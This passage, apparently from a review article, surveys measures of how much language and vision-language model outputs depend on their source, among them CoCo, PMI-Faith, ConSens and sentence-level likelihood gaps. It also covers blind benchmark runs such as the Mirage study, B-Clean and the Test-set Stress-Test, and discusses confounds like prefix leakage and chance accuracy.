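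Tokenisation adds another distortion. If one model's tokeniser splits "Rome" into two tokens, and the first makes the second certain, the total score is still 3.56 but the mean per token is 1.78. Bugliarello and colleagues avoided this by using totals per sentence. Totals don't correct for differences in the probabilities the models learned, so Mohammed and Niculae warn against comparing the size of CXMI between their systems and mainly compare its sign.

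It is safer to compare conditions within each model before comparing the models. Du and colleagues did this when they studied model size. For each Pythia model, they measured the difference in susceptibility between real and invented names, relative to the spread of that model's own scores. The difference generally grew with model size. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference in any relation, perhaps because it had stored too little information about the real names to treat them differently.

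## Scoring finished answers with and without their source

A dependence score is useful to a reader if it picks out the parts of an answer that the source doesn't support. Researchers test this on model-written answers that people have already checked against the source. A scoring model computes the probability of each token in the answer twice, once with the source in its prompt and once without. Researchers then check whether the probabilities change less in the parts that people marked as unsupported than in the rest.

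The answer has to stay fixed because a second answer, written without the source, might diverge from the first at the third word, and later differences would be partly due to that word. Rong, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this trajectory variation in *OmniConfess* and freeze the answer to avoid it.

### Summaries, translations and dialogue

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, applied the design to news summaries with a score called CoCo. They reason that a summary reflects both the article and a language prior, the word patterns the model learned in training. A model trained on many uses of "green leaves" may write it even when the article is about red maple leaves. CoCo takes a word's probability given the article, subtracts its probability when the relevant parts of the article are masked, and averages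 the differences. It counts only key words such as nouns and verbs, because words like "of" are easy to predict either way.

In one example, an article reports that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "The American". CoCo scores "Monday" at 0.63, "Augusta" at 0.41 and "American" at 0.03. Woods is American, but the article doesn't mention it, so the low score correctly marks a word that is true but unsupported.

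Xie and colleagues masked parts of the article because they expected an empty one to make the summarizer give almost every word a probability near zero. Masking whole sentences worked best on most of their data. On 235 summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, it gave a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier metric. The correlation was 0.56 when they masked single tokens, perhaps because the model could guess these from their neighbours, and 0.55 when they masked the whole article. On another news dataset, XSum, the best correlation was only 0.24, though still higher than that of the earlier metrics.

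Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, were less worried about empty input because they found that BART, the model that Xie and colleagues mainly used for scoring, worked well without an article. They compared the summarizer's next-token distribution with the article to two distributions produced without it, one from the same summarizer and one from the general BART model before summarization training. Their distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens and runs from 0 to 2. They classed a token as language-model-like if both distances were below 0.5 and as context-dependent if both were above 0.5.

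On XSum, 17.6% of tokens were language-model-like and 69.6% were context-dependent. About half of the language-model-like tokens were prepositions and determiners, but 13.5% were nouns, and some were parts of names, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Low dependence is therefore normal for many of the words in a summary, which is a reason to filter words as CoCo does.

For a few per cent of tokens, the two comparisons gave opposite results. One summary in the CNN and Daily Mail data begins "Danny Welbeck was named man of the". The summarizer continues with "match" if it has the article and "year" if it doesn't, each with a probability of 0.99. The general BART model also gives "match" a probability of 0.99 without the article. So "match" depends heavily on the article by one comparison and hardly at all by the other. The article does contain the phrase "man of the match".

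Xu and Durrett sorted tokens by their dependence on the source but didn't ask people which tokens needed it. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) compared context dependence with human annotations in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method, PECoRe, translates a sentence with the preceding text as context, rescores the translation without it, and tags the tokens whose scores are more than one standard deviation above the average for that example. The annotations covered 650 English-French examples in which the right word (such as "ils" or "elles" for "they") depends on the preceding text.

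Scores for the chosen word alone agreed well with the annotations where the model needed the context to get the word right, but less well across all examples. One reason is that models often guess correctly without the context. On one of the test sets, the larger of the two bilingual models chose the right pronoun in 83% of translations, but it needed the context in only 58%. In the other 25%, a habit such as defaulting to the masculine was enough to get the pronoun right. An annotator marks such a pronoun as sensitive to context because a careful translator would check, but the context may barely change the model's probabilities.

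PECoRe also showed that strong dependence on context can cause errors. In one passage, South Africa beat Zambia 26-00, and an earlier sentence said that the games began at 10:00. With that sentence in the context, a model translated the score as "26:00".

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied PMI to dialogue in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*. Their score, PMI-Faith, is the PMI of a reply and a document, with the conversation so far included in both the run with the document and the run without it. They tested it on BEGIN, a benchmark of 11,059 replies, of which human annotators judged 23.3% fully attributable to the document. The usual measure for such tests is the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported item above a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance. PMI-Faith reached 0.907, and the best earlier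 metric, a count of shared words, reached 0.804. Leaving out the conversation lowered PMI-Faith's AUC to 0.861, since some replies make sense only in response to what came before.

The 0.907 may overstate how well the method detects specific invented claims. Nandwani and colleagues grouped generic replies with the unsupported ones. A reply such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic" hardly depends on any document, so a dependence score catches it easily.

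Mohamed Aly Bouke, reviewing these scores in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, describes another from 2023, FFLM, which combines changes in probability with and without the source into a single score for a summary. ConSens, from Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, does something similar for answers to questions. It uses perplexity, which for a single word is 1 divided by its probability. With $P_E$ for the average perplexity of the answer's words without the context and $P_C$ for the average with it, their formula simplifies to

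$$\mathrm{ConSens}=\frac{P_E-P_C}{P_E+P_C}$$

The ConSens score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the context makes the answer easier to predict. It ignores function words and words that already appear in the question. For the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist", a sentence about Baker's work on protein design gives a score of 0.91 when used as context. A sentence about an English footballer of the same name gives −0.94, because it makes "biochemist" about 49 times less likely.

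In their first experiment, Vankov and colleagues used pairs of answers that ChatGPT had written, one with a Wikipedia passage and one from memory. ConSens averaged 0.83 for answers written with the passage and −0.34 for those written from memory, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.92. The labels record how ChatGPT produced each answer, so they are closer to measuring grounding than labels that record whether the passage supports the answer. However, ChatGPT may borrow wording from a passage it is given, and that alone would raise the score. Vankov and colleagues did check a general measure of similarity between answer and passage, and its AUC was only 0.62.

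Their second experiment controls for wording better, because it holds the answer fixed and changes the context. They took 657 questions about biomedical abstracts and, for each question, removed the two sentences it was about. The average score fell from 0.95 to 0.27. The AUC for telling the two versions apart was 0.93, compared with 0.75 for a commercial tool that asks GPT-4 Turbo to check each point in the answer. In a third experiment, with three retrieved abstracts per question, removing the correct one gave the lowest score in 89% of cases. The GPT-4 Turbo tool did slightly better in this experiment, at 0.91 against 0.88.

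### Finding one unsupported sentence

Most of these scores cover a whole summary, reply or answer, but a reader usually wants to know which sentence to distrust. Bouke (2026) calculated the likelihood gap for each sentence in answers based on retrieved text and other documents, and compared it with stronger methods on the same sentences. His main benchmark was RAGTruth, in which human annotators marked the exact unsupported passages. He sampled 600 responses, half of which contained at least one such passage. He also used 884 meeting summaries from TofuEval and 598 short answers from RAGBench to questions in six domains. Each source document appeared in only one of the development and test sets, so that earlier exposure to a document couldn't improve a trained detector's test score.

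Six open models from four families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored the answers. On RAGTruth, the gap reached an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 for individual sentences without any training, so a scorer ten times larger added little. Plain perplexity, which needs only the run with the source, reached 0.597 to 0.666, and sentence length reached about 0.55. Bouke also trained a small classifier on the gap, the effects of removing single chunks, perplexity and length, which raised the best AUC to 0.773.

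Scoring each sentence by its own gap instead of the whole answer's gap raised the AUC by 0.057 on RAGTruth, 0.033 on TofuEval and 0.071 on RAGBench. Sentence gaps can also help detect whether an answer contains any unsupported sentence. When Bouke ranked RAGTruth answers by their lowest sentence score instead of their average, the AUC rose from 0.736 to 0.814 with the largest scorer. The difference was not significant with the smaller scorers or on RAGBench. This comparison tests the likelihood gap but does not reproduce ConSens, because Bouke did not filter out function words.

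He tested five verifiers, which are other methods for checking whether a source supports a sentence. One is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to check facts against a document. ContextCite estimates the influence of each part of the context by removing many random combinations of parts. The last is an LLM judge, a 14-billion-parameter language model that answers whether the source supports the sentence. The table gives the sentence-level AUC for the best variant of each verifier and for the gap computed with the largest scorer.

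| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Gap and other features, trained | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Likelihood gap, untrained | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

The judge is clearly the most accurate, but it takes about 20,376 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, 47 times the 429 billion that the gap takes with the smallest scorer. With that scorer, however, the gap's AUC on RAGTruth was 0.717, not 0.745. MiniCheck, given the full source, takes about 717 billion operations and reaches 0.831. The gap therefore takes far less computation than the judge, but only modestly less than a trained checker that is much more accurate. A stronger reason to use the gap is that it works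 with any competent language model and needs no labelled examples, except to choose a threshold for raising an alarm.

Adding the dependence features to the weaker verifiers raised their AUC on RAGTruth by 0.03 to 0.07. It did not improve full-context MiniCheck or the judge, and on TofuEval it lowered the judge's AUC from 0.881 to 0.851.

Averaged over a sentence, the two versions of the Jensen-Shannon divergence had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.61, lower than perplexity's, even though KL divergence did at least as well as the scores for single words in PECoRe's test. The tasks differ, which may explain this. Annotators of translations marked words that context should influence, and a large shift in either direction can reveal influence. In RAGTruth, annotators marked words that the source doesn't support, and a source that contradicts a sentence can also shift the distribution a lot. The gap is signed,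 so it tends to be low both for sentences the source doesn't mention and for those it contradicts. Bouke's trained version detected the two kinds of error about equally well, with AUCs of 0.770 for invented additions and 0.777 for contradictions.

His method also removes one chunk of the source at a time and shows the reader the chunk whose removal lowers a sentence's score most. For 120 supported sentences, three annotators judged that this chunk supported the sentence fully in 58% of cases and at least partly in 82.5%. The chunk is a good place to start checking, but the method can fail when two chunks contain the same fact, since removing either one leaves the other.

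### Short answers and the scorer's memory

The gap was weakest on RAGBench, at 0.603. Bouke attributes this to the scorer often being able to produce a short factual answer from memory. The source can then raise the answer's probability only slightly, so supported and unsupported sentences get similar scores. This is less of a problem for a summary of a particular meeting, because the scorer has no memory of what the participants said.

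This mechanism is real, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The gap lost 0.142 from RAGTruth to RAGBench, while MiniCheck lost 0.184 and the judge 0.139, although neither subtracts a run without the source. Something about RAGBench must be difficult for every method. It has the longest sources, and Bouke had to cut off part of the material in 23.4% of cases. The question format isn't the cause, because the trained version's AUC for the questions in RAGTruth was 0.800, its highest for any task there.

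The ConSens results weakly suggest that the scorer's memory affects the metric. In the experiment with three abstracts, the AUC was 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter scorer and 0.82 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model probably remembers more biomedicine, which may explain the lower AUC. Vankov and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they regard the results as largely independent of the scorer.

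### Whose dependence the score describes

None of Bouke's six scorers generated the answers they scored. Researchers often use a separate scorer deliberately. Xie and colleagues did so because they thought a model might be biased in favour of its own summaries, and a separate scorer can also check answers from a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available. But the score then measures how much the *scorer* depends on the source. Suppose a large model generates an obscure date it learned in training, and the retrieved passage happens to give the same date. A small scorer that hasn't learned the date will show a large gap, so the sentence will look grounded even though the large model didn't use the passage.

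Agreement among several scorers doesn't solve this, since none of them can observe how the author produced the answer. Human labels don't solve it either, because RAGTruth's annotators compared two texts and could judge support but not how the author arrived at a sentence. If a model recalls a fact that the source also states, the annotators count it as supported, and a low gap counts as a false alarm even though it might correctly show that the author didn't rely on the source. An AUC of 0.745 therefore measures how well the scorer's dependence on the source predicts support, which MiniCheck predicts better. Sarti and colleagues used the author as its own scorer, which at least measures the dependence of the model that wrote the answer.

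### Prefix leakage

Even when the model that wrote an answer also scores it, the run without the source still includes the answer's earlier words, which can contain information from the source. We can call this *prefix leakage*.

An answer based on an internal memo might read, "The warehouse closes on 14 March. Staff must collect their belongings by 14 March." In this example, the probabilities are invented and each date counts as one token. The first date has a probability of 0.9 with the memo and 0.002 without it. The second has a probability of 0.95 with the memo and 0.85 without it, because the scorer can copy the date from the first sentence. The gap in natural log probability is 6.11 for the first date and 0.11 for the second. The memo supports both dates, but a detector that works sentence by sentence may flag the second sentence as unsupported.

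Leakage changes only how the answer's PMI is divided among its tokens, since the token gaps still add up to that PMI. The first mention of a fact gets most of the credit. This matters little for PMI-Faith, which uses the total, but more for Bouke's score for single sentences, which otherwise has the advantage of showing which sentence contains the error.

Leakage also happens within a phrase, when one word makes the next predictable. In Xu and Durrett's data, "Khan" after "Sadiq" hardly depends on the article, although the article is about Sadiq Khan. In the ConSens example, "biologist" has a perplexity of 1.61 without any context and 1.72 with the sentence about Baker's research, because "computational" already makes it predictable. The average log-ratio is 3.05 for "biochemist" and "computational", and including "biologist" lowers it to 2.01. ConSens barely changes, because it averages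 perplexities before taking their ratio, and the high perplexities of the other two words dominate that average.

### Whether dependence fades as an answer grows

*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero et al., 2024) uses the *prompt dependency measure*, which compares the next-token distributions with and without the image. In the model LLaVA's captions for everyday photographs, this measure fell as the caption grew, and the captions mentioned more objects that weren't in the picture. Favero and colleagues conclude that the model gradually neglects the image and falls back on its language prior, but prefix leakage could also explain the fall in the measure.

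Leakage would produce the same fall in a model that never neglected the image. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that fading is not necessarily a problem if the caption already contains the relevant information. They note that "Peanut bu" is enough to predict the rest of "butter" at any point in a caption.

The rise in invented objects is better evidence for neglect, since leakage alone gives no reason to expect it. But Favero and colleagues report the number of invented objects at each position, not their share of all the objects mentioned there. Captions tend to open with phrases like "The image features", so the earliest positions contain few objects of any kind. Captions also tend to mention the largest and most obvious objects first, so the later ones may be harder to recognise.

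A result from a different task is more persuasive. The model answers yes or no to questions such as whether a dog is present, with a fixed block of instructions and the question placed between the image and the answer. Favero and colleagues report that this text also weakens the image's influence. Fixed instructions carry no information about the picture, so leakage from them can't be the cause. A decoding rule that gives the image more weight as the caption grows also reduced the share of invented objects, which supports their case. Some of the fading is therefore probably real, but how much is unclear. A tester could measure this by scoring the same word after a real caption and after neutral text of equal length. Leakage would account for any part of the fading that disappeared with the neutral text.

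Rong and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that handle text, images, audio and video. They removed one of these channels at a time, rescored the frozen answer, and added up the absolute changes in each token's log-probability. In hallucinated outputs, the first third of the answer accounted for 49.8% of the total, so an early token depended on these channels about twice as much as a later one. On average, a fifth of the tokens accounted for 82% of the total, so averaging over all tokens can greatly dilute the measured dependence.

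The first figure is based on absolute changes, which don't distinguish good influence from bad, so it doesn't show that models hallucinate because they stop using their evidence. If the sound of barking leads a model to report a dog that isn't in the picture, removing the audio causes a large change, and the error counts as strong dependence. Rong and colleagues also calculated these figures only for hallucinated outputs. Leakage is a reason to expect that dependence comes early in accurate answers too, so accurate answers would need the same measurement before the concentration could be treated as a mark of hallucination.

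## Benchmarks answered with the input withheld

Testers can also remove part of a benchmark item, such as the document, the image or even the question, and count how often the model still answers correctly. This experiment is cruder than rescoring, but it doesn't require a finished answer or its token probabilities. If a model scores 50% on four-option questions about photographs it hasn't received, it must be getting something from the text, because random guessing would score 25%.

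Researchers run this experiment in two ways. In a *partial-input baseline*, they train a new model on the incomplete items to measure how well the remaining text predicts the answer. In a *blind run*, they test an existing model with the input missing. This is a no-context run scored by accuracy instead of probability.

### From hypotheses to answer options

The method became well known through natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. In 2018, two research groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. One classifier scored 35 points higher than always choosing the most common label would, according to *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can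 ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022). The workers had left clues to the label in their wording. For example, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) mentions that "no", "sleeping" and "cat" often appeared in contradictions.

Visual question answering had the same problem. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace question-only baselines back to the original VQA benchmark. Its successor, VQA v2, pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers, so a model that ignores the image and gives the same answer both times must get at least one wrong.

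In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options, without the questions, from three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (science questions), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The models had no special training, but their prompts included 5 to 25 worked examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

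One possible explanation is that the models had memorized the tests. Balepur and colleagues checked this by giving models the question with the four options left blank, omitted or all replaced with the correct answer, so that a model could find the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy rose above the most-common-letter baseline only once, and only slightly. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized the letters, but none of the three prompts could detect a model that remembered only the text of the correct answer.

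Another explanation is that some options look right by themselves. To test this, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true. They converted the verdicts into a score comparable with four-way accuracy. If $T$ is the set of options the model judges true and $g$ is the correct option, then

$$\mathrm{score}=\begin{cases}0.25 & \text{if } T \text{ is empty}\\ 1/|T| & \text{if } g\in T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

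A model that accepts two options, one of them correct, scores 0.5, the expected score from picking one of the two at random. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they saw each option alone than when they saw all four together, so they were probably comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have been enough to identify the correct answer.

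A model might also infer the question from the choices. When Balepur and colleagues asked models to guess the question and then answer it, accuracy was similar to that of the choices-only prompt. LLaMA-2 picked the right option and invented a question that one of the options answered on 43 of the ARC items they examined, and in 42% of those 43 the invented question meant the same as the original. Success on a partial item can therefore come from sensible inference about the missing part as well as from a quirk of the dataset.

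### Images that were never sent

*Mirage*, by a Stanford group (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), first tests how models respond when a question mentions an image that isn't there. The test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories. The prompts don't mention that the image is missing. GPT-5 judged each response, which counted as a "mirage" unless GPT-5 flagged it as noting the absence or expressing uncertainty.

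The models Asadi and colleagues tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Gemini 3 Pro answered the question above with a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical detail.

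They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. It reported diseases more often than it found nothing wrong or declined, and its diagnoses included melanoma and heart attacks, which would need urgent treatment. The prompt in this experiment falsely stated that an image was attached, so the model had some reason to go along with the request. The consumer apps flagged missing images more often than the developer interfaces did, but only when the prompt didn't mention an attachment.

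An answer that describes visual details is therefore poor evidence that the model used an image. But these experiments only test models without an image. A model that makes up a licence plate number when the photograph fails to upload may still read the plate when it receives the photograph.

Asadi and colleagues then ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without images. Three are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). The other three are general: MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), Video-MMMU and Video-MME (both video). They define the mirage score as accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. Without the images, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top of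 that range.

The main prompts name the benchmark, which may have helped the models answer. In a separate test, telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark it was answering raised its blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues suspect the models had learned patterns from public copies of the data.

To test how well a model could do from text alone, researchers trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On the private test set, this model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 predates the benchmark by about nine months, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

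This result seriously undermines ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays, because the text-only model could score well from clues in the wording. It is weaker evidence about the frontier models, which, like the radiologists, hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result doesn't show whether a particular model with access to the images relies on those clues.

Blind accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. Asadi and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ordinary blind run with one in which the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower in the guessing run on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the ordinary blind run did better in 23, the guessing run did better in 5, and they tied in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two different ways, and that when told to guess, it reasons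 cautiously from the text and misses hidden patterns that it otherwise exploits. That may be right, but the extra instruction could also have changed how long the model reasoned or how it chose between options, and they acknowledge that they did not examine the mechanism directly. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who look for guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

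### Subtracting chance

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as accuracy that survives without the image, so it understates how much the image matters, especially when questions have few options. Suppose a model scores 70% with the image and 50% without it on four-option questions. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, though random guessing alone would get 25% of the questions right.

The correction is standard. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses randomly on the rest, its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)c$, where $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. So $k=(a-c)/(1-c)$. In the example, the model knows a third of the answers blind and 60% with the image. For blind accuracy $b$ and accuracy $s$ with the image, the ratio of the two shares is

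$$\frac{b-c}{s-c}=\frac{50-25}{70-25}\approx 56\%$$

Asadi and colleagues report enough counts to make this correction for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, so chance accuracy is 20%. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four, so chance accuracy is 25%. All the figures below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind | With images | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
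|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
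| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

The average of the nine ratios falls from 63% to 47%. That is still high for models with no image, so the main finding holds, though it is weaker. The differences between models also become clearer. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them.

Asadi and colleagues also report that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy gained from images in every pair they tested. The counts are inconsistent with this for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and on MicroVQA, where images added 36.7 points to a blind score of 32.1. The counts may come from a different run.

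The correction would matter most for VQA-RAD, whose 430 test questions all have yes-or-no answers. A coin toss scores 50%, and images could add at most another 50 points. If a model with images scored 70%, the coin's mirage score would be 71%. Some of the apparent vulnerability of the medical benchmarks may be due to this format. Subtracting 50% would not fully correct for it, because if most of the answers are "no", a model can beat a coin by always answering "no".

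Chance also complicates B-Clean, the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose. They run every candidate model without the images, remove each question that *any* of them gets right, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With three models, this removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. Three models guessing independently at random would lead to the removal of 49% of a five-option benchmark and 58% of a four-option one, even if every question required the image. A large share of the questions B-Clean discards may therefore be valid ones that a model guessed correctly.

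On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The cleaning had removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image. When an image doesn't help, the model may repeat the guess it makes without one, which is wrong on every remaining question. The low score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can't read microscope images. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The ranking of those models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

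### Knowledge and patterns in the test

A model can do well with the input withheld because it knows something about the world or because the test has predictable answers. Brown and colleagues separate these two causes with the Test-set Stress-Test (TsT). They split a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been used for testing. The difference between this score and the same model's score before training measures how much it learned from patterns in the test.

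For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the answer is to the correct value.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
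| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms in videos, and CV-Bench tests basic visual skills such as judging depth. Both use questions generated from templates, and the patterns are easy to see. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them.

MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro derives, shows the other kind of success. Training on its questions barely changed Qwen2-7B's score (−0.7), yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's result mostly to knowledge from pretraining. Qwen2-7B's change depends somewhat on the scoring rule. It becomes +5.4 if only the model's first choice counts, still far below the gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench.

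An ordinary blind run can miss patterns like these. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% both on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that need the image, and on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. This matters in practice because a developer may train on new questions from the same templates. When Brown and colleagues did this with a video model, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so almost all of the improvement could have come from learning the answer patterns.

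They also pruned VSI-Bench more carefully than B-Clean does. Hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions because their answers were predictable, which lowered the trained model's blind score from 44.7 to 32.0. The model's advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the advantage stayed at 12.4 on average, so it grew because of which questions were removed, not because the test was smaller. The effect was large for only two of the seven models they tried, both of which started with high blind scores.

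### When blind accuracy collapses

Some image benchmarks are hard to answer without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each, the hardest of them from the image alone. Six open models with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters scored 1–9% on these questions without the images. Even on the original questions, they scored 5–9% without the images and 40–69% with them.

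At first sight this conflicts with the Stanford results. But random guessing would score 25% on four-option questions, so scores of 1–9% suggest that most of these questions require the model to produce an answer without options, or that the models declined to answer. Reading a number off a chart is hard to fake without options. The models also differ, as Singla and colleagues tested smaller ones and did not run the blind comparison on proprietary systems. They conclude that the questions can't be answered from text, which is safe for those six models but unproven for larger ones with more knowledge. (They go on to train a small model with rewards for correct answers, one of several ways to make models use the image more.)

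Questions about cause and effect gave the opposite result. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions, each with a short story, a description of which variables affect which, and some probabilities. Formal causal reasoning needs the description, because the same probabilities can imply different things under different causal structures. When Clarke and colleagues removed the description, the background conditions, or both, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points across five frontier models.

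The models may still have used the prompt. Many of the questions ask whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome, and a model can usually answer by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. When Clarke and colleagues removed some or all of the probabilities, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they take as chance. They describe another model's 63.9% on the full questions as close to chance, so a score of 61% without the numbers is weak evidence that a model can answer without them.

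In a further test, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to about zero on one question that it had always answered correctly. Its answer depended completely on this irrelevant word and hardly at all on the relevant information.

### Filtering questions about documents

A blind run that withholds documents is a *closed-book* test, in which the model answers from memory. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models questions that require facts from several documents, without supplying them. GPT-4o matched the reference answer exactly on 41% of questions from HotpotQA, 35% from 2WikiMQA and 27% from MuSiQue. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26%, 24% and 9%. Random guessing is less likely to inflate these scores than multiple-choice scores, because the model has to produce a name or a date rather than a letter.

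Fang and colleagues call this knowledge leakage and treat it as a sign that the benchmarks were in the training data. That is possible, but HotpotQA asks about public facts, which a model could have learned from other sources. The distinction hardly matters for a test of grounding, since the model could answer without the documents either way. Search agents present the same difficulty because they may be able to answer a question before they search.

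Benchmark designers can remove the questions that models answer correctly without the input. In *RECON*, Arya (2026) did this for a benchmark of 1,604 questions about 24 long case files on crimes, patients and financial transactions. Three models attempted every question without the case file, and Arya removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of them got right. A computer program had generated the cases, so the models presumably guessed from clues in the questions rather than recalling facts.

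Arya's two-out-of-three rule is much less strict than B-Clean's. If three models guessed independently at random on four-option questions, Arya's rule would remove 16% of the questions and B-Clean's would remove 58%. The expected share is lower for RECON because it also includes formats that are harder to guess and its prompts let the model abstain. Still, the models may have guessed the answers to some of the 190 removed questions, and some questions answerable without the input probably remain because only one model found the clue.

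Another approach is to write tasks whose answers a model shouldn't already know. In *CL-bench* (2026), experts supply contexts that contain unpublished or very obscure knowledge, such as invented rules, and the model has to apply it. Without the context, GPT-5.1 completed 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results in which it completed 23.7% of the benchmark with the context.

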